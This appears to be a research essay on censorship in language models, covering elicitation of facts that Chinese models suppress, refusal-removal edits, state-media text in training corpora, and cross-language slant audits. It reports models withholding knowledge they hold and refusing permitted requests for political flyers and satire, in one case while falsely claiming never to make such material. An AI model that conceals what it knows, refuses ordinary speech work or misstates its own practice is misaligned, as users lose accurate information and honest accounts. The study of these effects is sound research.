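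### Recovering facts without teaching them

The strongest evidence that Chinese models contain suppressed facts comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026). They wrote questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and Tiananmen, and kept 90 that Qwen3 often answered falsely. They took more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check them. They counted how many of these facts each Qwen model stated correctly across ten answers to each question.

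The answers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model included 26% of the facts. After further training on general examples of honesty, its answers included 73%. The examples contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so they could not have supplied the missing facts.

The 73% may understate what the model had learned. The model may never have learned the other facts, but it may also still have been suppressing them or have left them out, as GPT-4.1-mini sometimes did. Casademunt and colleagues tended to choose questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so their questions favoured subjects Qwen was known to have some knowledge of. None of their methods removed all the false answers. Two methods that changed only the text given to the model raised honesty on the larger DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5, so the result is not limited to small Qwen models.

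When the researchers presented Qwen3's own answers to it as another model's work, it also judged their accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. This would be difficult without knowing some of the relevant facts, although Qwen3 might have relied partly on recognising the style of official prose.

DeepSeek's written reasoning shows suppression more directly. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 politically sensitive topics and found only 12 for which DeepSeek returned an error or nothing. On other topics, sensitive terms appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, so the model had at least some of the material it left out.

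Other researchers have looked for suppression in a model's internal activity. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that weakening one pattern of activity led a small DeepSeek model to explain why Tiananmen is a taboo subject and mention government censorship. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) identified a small set of components in Qwen3-8B that link recognising a subject to refusing it.

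A model can recognise a subject without containing facts about it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate politically sensitive prompts perfectly from ordinary ones, but it separated food from technology just as well. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found signs that Qwen2.5 processes China-related subjects unusually. Neither result shows which facts the models contain.

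Attempts to remove censorship can also fail in ways that look like ignorance. Frank reduced political censorship in four models and reports that three of them, including a Microsoft model, then gave accurate answers. The improvement across those three models was small, from 15 to 17 accurate answers out of 32.

After modification, the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing and made things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Of its 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and only 1% were accurate. Removing the censorship probably also damaged the model's memory of the events, because many of its answers were incoherent and another model in the same family stated most of the facts after honesty training. Contrary to the simplest prediction, a wrong answer after modification is therefore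 poor evidence that a fact was missing, although a correct and specific answer is good evidence that it was there.

### Modified versions and the risk of teaching the answer

Several companies have released versions of Chinese models with less censorship. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Interpretic AI tested its October 2026 version of Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese on 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's list. Another language model judged 98 of the original model's answers (86.7%) to be censored, compared with 4 of the modified version's (3.5%).

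Those figures show that the model now answers, but not that its answers are correct, as Interpretic cautions. An answer that substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen might well be graded as uncensored. The company did not name the model that graded the answers, described its change only as a "targeted weight edit", and published no paper or code.

Hirundo, another company, gave the programming model Qwen3-Coder extra training meant to remove unwanted behaviour. On Hirundo's own test, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) announced a modified Qwen model made without new training data. In 2026, Multiverse Computing did similar work on GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 and reported higher response rates on an internal test.

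*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes one approach to R1 as training on factual answers to the questions the model used to avoid. If R1 had never learned who Wei Jingsheng was, but the new training examples called him a democracy activist, the fine-tuned model would still identify him correctly. Its correct answer therefore wouldn't show what it had learned in DeepSeek's pretraining.

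| Modified model | Change | Could the change have taught facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning | Yes, if the examples covered the same subjects |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | Extra training against unwanted behaviour | Possibly |
| Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B | Edit to the weights | Unlikely, if the description is complete |
| Multiverse's Qwen3-Next-80B | Edit with no new training data | No, by the company's account |
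| Qwen3 in the honesty experiment | Training on unrelated examples | No |

The experiment in the last row deals best with this problem because it checked specific facts and avoided the sensitive subjects. Training text written by a Western model might still have influenced the results by passing on some of that model's habits. This explanation is unlikely, because Casademunt and colleagues found that training data written by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

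How quickly a model's answers change with further training is also a clue to whether it already had the information, though an uncertain one. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, notes that post-training alters a model less deeply than pretraining and that further training can undo it. If a little training on unrelated text brings back a detailed account of 1989, the model almost certainly contained that information already. However, Casademunt and colleagues cite a finding by Rager and colleagues that refusals in line with the party's position persist even in supposedly uncensored versions of models.

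### What a clean test would need

A clean test would start with a known training corpus, so that researchers could check whether it contained a given fact. The developers of the best-known Chinese models do not publish their corpora, but researchers could run a controlled comparison with an open one such as Olmo 3's. They could train one small model after deleting every document about an event, train another on the full corpus, and then teach only the second to refuse questions about the event. If the same modification to remove refusals led the second model to give correct details but not the first, the method would be reasonable to try on Qwen or DeepSeek.

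The questions would have to be about details that are hard to guess. In one question, Casademunt and colleagues ask which symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests. A model could guess "candles" from almost any memorial but could hardly guess the "Goddess of Democracy", a statue that students built in the square. Questions about invented massacres would also help, because a model that confidently describes them is making up its answers.

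Researchers would also need to ask the base, chat and modified versions the same questions in several languages. Results from base models need careful interpretation, because some developers may have mixed chat examples into pretraining. Human readers should also check the answers. In Frank's study, the AI judge Gemini labelled 43 answers as evading the subject in the party's favour, but a human reader agreed on only 14.

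Even then, a result for Tiananmen would not apply to every censored fact. Thousands of English pages describe the killings of 1989, so a Chinese developer who uses foreign text would have to work hard to keep them out. But if only local people described a small-town protest, in Weibo posts that censors deleted within the hour, a model probably has no knowledge of it to withhold, whether its developer is in Hangzhou or California.

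## How much state-controlled text is in open training corpora

The text that propaganda adds to training corpora is easier to count than the text that censorship removes, because the added text is still there. In CulturaX, a large open corpus, about 1.6% of the Chinese documents share long passages with text that the Chinese state scripted or curated, and the share reaches 24% on some political subjects. State-controlled outlets supply well under 1% of English web pages but a much larger part of the little text available in languages such as Turkmen. These figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted as state text.

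### Matching scripted articles to web pages

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, published between 2012 and 2022, that earlier research traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or other central bodies. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

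They compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, which comes from Common Crawl. Software split each text into words and listed every run of five consecutive words. Two texts matched if their lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. If no run occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in text A × runs in text B).

To match, two texts with 500 runs each would need to share 100, and a 2,000-run web page would need to share 200 with a 500-run article. The method misses some copies on very long pages, because a page more than 25 times as long as the article would not match even if it contained the whole article.

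Two research assistants checked a sample of the pairs. Among those just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other said 95%.

The search found 3.1 million Chinese documents that overlapped with official text, or 1.64% of the total. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate. For documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, with the highest rate for plenums, the periodic meetings of the party's Central Committee. The overall rate also depends on how developers cleaned the crawl. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, reports rates of up to 2.1% among the five datasets combined in CulturaX.

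Most matching pages share only some passages with official text, and many are jumbles of unrelated content. The ten sites with the most matches include the Xinhua news agency and the central government, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. These ten sites account for about 21,000 matches, less than 1% of the total. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked a list of state outlets would therefore miss most of the official wording, because it has spread so widely across the Chinese web.

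The method also counts copied text regardless of why someone copied it. An exile who quoted a speech by Xi at length to criticise it could produce a match. But the two collections leave out most of what state media publish. When the researchers compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and transcripts of the state television news, a larger share matched.

Copies of official text appear in 1.64% of documents, and copies of Chinese Wikipedia articles appear in 0.13%. Official text is therefore about 12 times as common, a large difference for collections of similar size. The paper's best-known comparison is that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's domain. This exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of official text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site.

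### Testing commercial models for memorised phrases

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot search them. Waight and colleagues instead tested whether the companies' models could finish official sentences from memory. Models memorise only a little of their training text, mostly passages that occur many times. The researchers therefore used a statistical method to pick 1,000 common 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages.

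The researchers gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the model's ending into the real one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases. Under a stricter limit of 20%, they completed about half as many official phrases.

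Official Chinese is full of set expressions, so the researchers checked whether the models could simply have guessed the endings. The ordinary phrases should have been easier to guess, because 44% of them had openings that led to only one ending in a sample of CulturaX, compared with 6% of the official ones. Many of the ordinary phrases were legal boilerplate, such as a notice that a website does not necessarily agree with the articles it reprints.

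A harder test used three-sentence passages, chosen at random from 6,499 articles whose scripts had appeared in at least 30 newspapers on the same day. The five models together reproduced 37 of the passages, or 0.6%. Claude 3 Opus completed word for word a passage about training legal officials to be loyal to the party. Four models completed a condolence message that Xi sent to Vladimir Putin after a plane caught fire in Moscow. That is weaker evidence, because such messages are formulaic and a model that had read several others could guess most of the wording.

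The tests are good evidence that all five models trained on official Chinese text, but they don't measure how much. A completion rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the Chinese training data was official, since the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised. The tests also don't show whether a model learned a phrase from the *People's Daily* or from the biotech company's website.

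Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated the phrase test on newer models and reports in *state media llm* that they completed the phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. *Memorization Evidence*, the project's page on the new test, lists ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the researchers searched the whole reply for the closest match, so a longer reply had more chances to contain one. They also told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within the same model avoids most of these problems, and the earlier result held in that comparison. The four other studies in the *Nature* paper test whether such text changes what models say about governments.

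### State media in English

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted web addresses instead of copied passages. They took a worldwide list of state and public media from the State Media Monitor database, found the outlets' web addresses, and extracted their pages from FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. It includes state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

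In the English crawls, state-controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That might suggest a flood of propaganda. But state and public media together made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013, and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the percentages shows what changed:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
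| Independent public media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

State-controlled outlets make up only a slightly larger share of English text than in 2013, while independent public media have almost disappeared from it. The shares fluctuated in between, and in early 2017 state and public media together reached 0.6% of English pages, with state-controlled outlets alone at nearly 0.4%.

Li and colleagues identify two turning points. In 2016, the number of pages from state-controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of state-controlled pages changed far less. The researchers attribute the 2024 change to publishers that told crawlers not to collect their pages. The state-controlled share was about 70% in late 2023, 81% in early 2024 and 93% by mid-2025. Changes in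 how Common Crawl selects pages could also have affected the trend.

Common Crawl keeps its old files, so a developer who combines all the crawls since 2013 still gets years of independent reporting on, for example, the annexation of Crimea. The loss is greatest for events since 2024, but even for those, a corpus may include private newspapers, which WorldStateMedia mostly leaves out. The 93% therefore describes only state and public media.

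### Small languages

State and public media make up a much larger share of the web in some small languages.

| Language | State and public media as a share of all pages | State-controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
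| Tibetan | 4.4% | 97.9% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share is not in itself a sign of censorship. Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, and Māori have high shares because public broadcasters publish in them and few other websites do.

Very little Uyghur text is needed to reach such a share. FineWeb-2 contains only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so 17.8% is roughly 30,000 articles. One outlet publishing 30 a day could produce that many in under three years. State media would need 113 million pages to reach the same share of the 636 million Chinese pages.

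The Uyghur figure also does not measure the share of Chinese propaganda. Outlets labelled as state-controlled supplied 58.5% of the state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages, and the other outlets had no label. The label does not identify which state controls an outlet. Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, had a Uyghur service that reported on the detention camps in Xinjiang, and any of its pages in the dataset would count as state-controlled.

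### Which outlets count as state-controlled

Radio Free Asia counts as state-controlled because State Media Monitor reclassified its parent, the US Agency for Global Media, from independent to state-controlled in 2025, the year the Trump administration set out to dismantle the agency. The agency also runs or funds Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year since 2013. As a result, the United States is the largest source of "state-controlled" English pages in the dataset (about 9.2 million), ahead of Russia (8.3 million). Most of these American pages date from before the reclassification. With the 2022 labels, the state-controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%. The share rises under either set of labels, but the widely quoted 93% depends partly on one agency's new classification.

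Fixed labels can also undercount state-controlled text. Many observers considered Poland's public television a mouthpiece of the governing party from 2016 until late 2023. But under the 2025 labels, 95% of the Polish outlets' non-English pages count as independent.

The state-controlled category also covers countries with very different political systems, and includes all the English pages from Qatar, Singapore and South Africa. South Africa has a free private press, so its 3.75 million pages do not come from a censored information ecosystem. A study of censorship would therefore need to classify countries as well as outlets. China ranks tenth in English, with 2.35 million pages, or about 3% of the English part of the dataset.

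### Two figures for Chinese

Matching passages gives a state-controlled share of 1.64% for Chinese text, while counting web addresses gives 0.2%. The gap seems to arise because both methods find official text on official sites, but only passage matching finds copies elsewhere. Just 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%.

A list of official addresses does miss copies on other sites, so the explanation is partly right, but the close agreement between the numbers is a coincidence. The 0.2% covers Chinese-language pages from every country's state and public media, a quarter of which came from independent outlets. China's own outlets contributed at most 419,000 of the 636 million pages, or less than 0.07%. The studies also used different lists of sites. Waight and colleagues included government websites and 3,383 Chinese news sites,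 some of them commercial, while Li and colleagues included only state and public media.

| Chinese-language documents counted | Corpus | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On any known Chinese government or news site | CulturaX | 7.64% |
| On a gov.cn or court website | CulturaX | 1.65% |
| Matching state-coordinated text, on any site | CulturaX | 1.64% |
| Matching state-coordinated text, on a known government or news site | CulturaX | about 0.2% |
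| From any country's state or public media | FineWeb-2 | 0.2% |
| From China's state media | FineWeb-2 | under 0.07% |

The largest figure is more than 100 times the smallest. The 7.64% is too high as a measure of propaganda, because the commercial news sites it counts also publish football results and financial news. The figure of under 0.07% may be too low, because the extract Li and colleagues print from their list gives the address of Xinhua's English section, so the search may have missed some of the agency's Chinese pages.

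Passage matching is the best of these measures for estimating what a model learns, because a model learns the same wording from a script whether the script appears on Xinhua's site or a machinery manufacturer's. Counting addresses is more useful for comparing countries, since collections of scripted articles like the Chinese one are hard to assemble for 136 countries.

### Why official text is easy to collect

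State media are free to read and usually publish a great deal, and in China different outlets print the same text. In a sample that Waight and colleagues used, about one in six scripted articles came from a script that at least 30 newspapers printed on the same day.

Developers also leave in some duplicates deliberately. The FineWeb team removed duplicates only within each crawl, because models trained on a corpus with all duplicates removed performed worse. A page that stays online unchanged can therefore appear once in every crawl that includes it. WorldStateMedia's 79 million English articles come from 21 million distinct addresses, so the average article appears nearly four times. Independent articles are repeated too, provided that their publishers continue to allow the crawler.

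Common Crawl excludes pages that require a login, including much of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). In China, where much conversation takes place inside apps, text from ministries and newspapers therefore makes up a larger share of the crawl than of what people read and write.

When an independent newspaper protects its income by putting up a paywall or blocking crawlers, open corpora lose its reporting, much as they would if a censor had removed the articles. AI companies can license some of this reporting, so their private corpora may contain more independent journalism than open corpora such as CulturaX or FineWeb. Universities and small developers who rely on free data have fewer ways to replace it.

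### What China withholds from foreigners

Censored states restrict foreign access to some material. Some Chinese government websites refuse connections from abroad. In 2023, CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, suspended foreign institutions' access to some of its collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. A crawler in the United States may therefore be unable to collect material that a developer in Beijing can open.

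CulturaX shows that foreign crawlers could once reach a good deal of this material. Government and court websites supplied 1.65% of its Chinese documents, and a CNKI search site was among its ten largest Chinese sources, with about 77,000 documents. However, the newest part of CulturaX dates from January 2023, before the CNKI restrictions, so it is weak evidence of what crawlers can collect now.

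These restrictions could reduce the amount of official text in foreign corpora, but they are unlikely to reduce the propaganda much. A government that wants foreigners to read a speech has no reason to block it, and newspapers and companies copy the speech onto hundreds of other sites. Statistics, court records and dissertations are more useful to developers but have fewer copies, so foreign corpora may lose more of them than of the propaganda. Chinese developers have a better chance of obtaining this material, although CNKI charges for access and holds papers under copyright.

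## What state-controlled text does to American models

American companies' models have memorised passages that the Chinese state scripted, so they must have trained on such text. Waight and colleagues examined whether this training changes the models' answers in the other four studies in their paper. Their training experiment shows that a small amount of scripted news can make an American model more favourable to the Chinese government. Their audits of commercial models found the differences one would expect if scripted text had affected those models in the same way, but cannot rule out every other cause. American models also refuse to help users criticise some foreign governments, but those refusals probably have a different cause.

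### Adding scripted news to a model

The experiment used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. Waight and colleagues made three copies and continued pretraining each on a different set of Chinese documents. The first set contained newspaper articles that the state had scripted. The second contained unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first set by broad topic, year and length. The third contained ordinary web pages from CulturaX, minus any that overlapped noticeably with official text.

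The researchers saved each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They gave every saved version, and the original, the same short post-training on 6,706 mostly English examples. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the retrained model's answer with the original's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the retrained model's answer about half the time.

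After only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the retrained model's answer almost 80% of the time. Each training example held at most 512 tokens, so the model was trained on no more than 3.3 million new tokens, while a full pretraining run uses trillions. According to the project's page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

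| Added text | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, a socialist state with a "hybrid" political system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, China is a democratic country |

Training on ordinary Chinese web pages could also lead the model to give false answers. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on these pages answered yes and incorrectly described China's electoral system as multi-party.

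The three copies differed only in the added text, so the text must have caused the differences in their answers, but it is less clear which feature of the text mattered. The researchers matched scripted and unscripted articles only on broad subjects such as business or local politics, so the scripted ones may have covered the party's achievements more. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. It could be close to 100% even if each answer gained only one favourable adjective.

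Commercial training differs from the experiment. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the Chinese articles last, and they point out that models tend to retain recent text better than text from early in training. The effect was weaker when they used Chinese instead of English examples for post-training. Companies do far more post-training than this, which might weaken the effect further. But the researchers got the same pattern with the newer Llama 3.1, so the result does not depend on one old model.

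The training also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many of its written characters, and then Korean. It was smaller in English. This suggests a test for commercial models whose training outsiders cannot alter. If these models picked up slant from Chinese state media, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

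### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, following a preregistered plan. They asked 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries in both languages. Some were about leaders, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good one, and others were about institutions, such as whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated every answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare both answers to a question in the same language without knowing which was the translation.

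For questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer that GPT-3.5 had originally given in Chinese to be more favourable. For the other questions, the average was 52.8%, close to chance, although most assistants chose the Chinese answer on some questions about other countries and the English one on others.

A larger test, which used AI judges to assess four models' answers to 828 questions about six countries, helps explain the variation. On questions about China, the judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. They also found the Chinese-language answers about Russia and North Korea more favourable, between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time depending on the model. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Chinese state media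 often defend other authoritarian governments, so training on their coverage could explain the results for Russia and North Korea.

For both companies, the larger model showed the larger gap. There was no sign in these four models that greater capability helps a model detect the contradiction between its Chinese and English answers.

These percentages compare a model with itself, so they don't show that American models are pro-Chinese overall. When Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the judge found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions in both languages. A user in China who asks GPT-4o in Chinese about the Communist Party would probably still get a more critical answer than from DeepSeek.

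### Questions from real users

Few people may ever ask a chatbot whether the National People's Congress is a rubber stamp, so the researchers looked at what people do ask in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They read a sample of 1,003 Chinese-language conversations that contained political keywords and found 98 about Chinese politics. They estimate that such conversations make up about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat.

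Only 29 of the 98 users wanted an opinion or information. Another 46 wanted the model to write something for them, usually a school essay or a work document. Slant could reach more people through an essay than through a chat, because the user passes the essay on to other readers, who may not know that a model wrote it.

The researchers then repeated the language comparison with 952 real questions that mentioned Xi or the party, 822 from WildChat and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese. Real questions are often loaded, like one in WildChat that asked why Chongqing is the safest city in China, but the English translation of a question carries the same assumption, so loaded questions cannot easily explain the gap.

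WildChat users are not representative of the Chinese public, most of whom cannot use ChatGPT without getting around the Great Firewall. The gap is most likely to affect Chinese speakers abroad and people in China who make the effort to reach a foreign chatbot, perhaps because they want an uncensored answer.

### Thirty-seven countries

The last study, the 37-country comparison of English and national languages described earlier, tested whether the pattern extends beyond China by asking the same four models 4,941 questions. It included only countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, so that one government's media could plausibly dominate what a model learns about the country in that language. Turkmenistan and Vietnam qualify, but Russia and the Arabic-speaking states are not among the 37.

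Models described countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. In the group with the most press freedom (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden), the Claude models showed no such gap, and the GPT models sometimes gave more favourable descriptions in English.

Estonian and Lithuanian are small languages, yet models showed no tilt towards the governments in the group these languages belong to. This is some evidence against the idea that models favour a government merely because they were trained on little text in its language. The test is imperfect, because much more text exists in Estonian than in Turkmen.

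The least free group contains India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Vietnam, whose media systems have little in common. India has competitive elections and many private newspapers. India and Pakistan both have a large English-language press, so the English answers about them partly draw on their own media.

Differences were much smaller on questions about leaders than on questions about countries and institutions, especially for the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging political figures. The choice of leaders may also have contributed. For most countries, two of the four were opposition figures, and the judge had to say which answer was more favourable to the country. Praise for an opposition leader might count as favourable to the country without being favourable to the government.

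All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the language comparison, the 37-country study and the memorisation test on the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026. The memorisation test included GPT-5.5. The differences between languages therefore persist in newer models, although nobody outside the companies can check how much state media those models trained on.

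### What the audits cannot rule out

Only the training experiment changed the text a model learned from and measured the result. The other three studies compared the answers of models that were already trained.

| Study | Comparison | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiment | One model with different added text | Scripted news causes slant in a small model | Commercial training is different |
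| Chinese and English questions | One model in two languages | Commercial models favour China more in Chinese | The languages differ in more than state media |
| Real users' questions | The same, with users' wording | The gap appears in questions people ask | The same |
| 37 countries | Gaps between languages across countries | Gaps are larger where the press is less free | Correlation only |

Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media explains all the results together better than any other hypothesis. This approach is reasonable when the companies keep their training data secret, but it depends on how well the other hypotheses fit the results.

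Another possible explanation is national sentiment. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, with or without censorship. The experiment partly supports this, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect, and if patriotism were the only cause, Norwegian answers should favour Norway. A weaker version of the explanation is still possible, because people may express more patriotism where the state controls schools and punishes critics. Training data would then reflect the government's influence even if none of the text came from state media.

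In a side study that avoids the problem of patriotic sentiment, Waight and colleagues asked three American models about childhood vaccination schedules in 59 countries, using each country's main language. The models gave the American schedule 65% to 78% of the time. Where the local schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local answer if the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to about 17% for one with 98%. Official text in a local language seems to influence the answers, but less than American text does.

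Translation is another possible cause. The Chinese word for "dictator" may not have quite the same force as the English one, and translation may soften an answer. The researchers had judges compare each pair of answers in both languages and averaged the results. In the 37-country study, they also replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, and the pattern held except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. They excluded languages that GPT-4o translated badly, but its Turkmen and Tajik are probably still worse than its Swedish, so poor translation could coincide with low press freedom.

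Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt reported in 2025 that ChatGPT gave a milder account of the Uyghurs in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. This difference is harder to blame on translation, because the two are ways of writing largely the same language. The Simplified answer did not mention the camps, which looks more like a result of censorship removing accusations than of scripted text adding praise. The training experiment did not test the effect of such removal. Public opinion could also explain the difference, since many people who write in Traditional characters live in Taiwan or Hong Kong and may think less well of Beijing.

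Using AI judges seems the least serious problem. The two answers in each language comparison came from the same model, so a judge that prefers its own writing would not systematically favour either. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave very similar verdicts on the Claude answers. For the China questions, correcting the AI judges' results with human labels barely changed them. Humans did not check the 37-country study in this way, so its results for languages such as Tajik depend on AI judges alone.

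Uneven post-training is harder to dismiss. If a company uses mainly English examples to teach its model to give balanced political answers, the model's Chinese answers would stay closer than its English ones to the web pages it learned from. State media could still cause the slant, but the size of the gap between the two languages would partly reflect how little post-training the company did in Chinese. The weaker effect after Chinese post-training in the Llama experiment is consistent with this.

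A model might also tailor its answers to the likely user, describing China favorably in Chinese because it predicts that the user would prefer that. This would produce the 37-country pattern only if the model made the same kind of prediction for Vietnamese speakers but not for Danish ones. That is possible, since a model could have learned from its training data which publics usually praise their governments.

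### Refusing to criticise foreign governments

Besides slanting its answers, a model could favour a foreign government by declining to help that government's critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this on ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek. The board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and is funded by money Meta placed in a trust. Meta's Llama was one of the models tested, but Meta had no role in the research.

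In March 2026, the board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian IP address. Including repeats, each model got up to 200 requests about each group of places.

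| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. For the overall average to reach 34%, those two together must have refused about two thirds of the requests about restrictive countries. The gap would remain without DeepSeek's two models, with averages of about 34% and 16%.

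The average is a poor guide to any one model, since two models refused nothing and GPT-5.2 treated both groups almost alike. The board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 27. Ten hand-picked places are also too few to separate the effect of speech laws from other things that the restrictive countries share.

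Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places. Taiwanese speech law cannot explain this difference. The model may have learned that Taiwan is a delicate subject, and Taiwan's dispute with Beijing is an obvious reason.

Models were more willing to write limericks than flyers, much as Chinese models are more willing to express opinions than to help people organise. Some gave reasons for refusing that their own behaviour contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced every requested flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined every request for one against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king, sometimes claiming that it never made such material about any political leader.

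### Why the refusals need another explanation

Gemini 3 Pro refused one request by saying "I am unable to generate content that critiques the King of Thailand", and cited lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. A model can learn about those laws without Thai state media, because foreign newspapers and human rights groups report on the prosecutions, often to condemn them. Gemini may have learned about the laws from such open text, and post-training may have taught it to avoid helping with anything illegal or dangerous. That could lead it to refuse even without any favourable view of the king.

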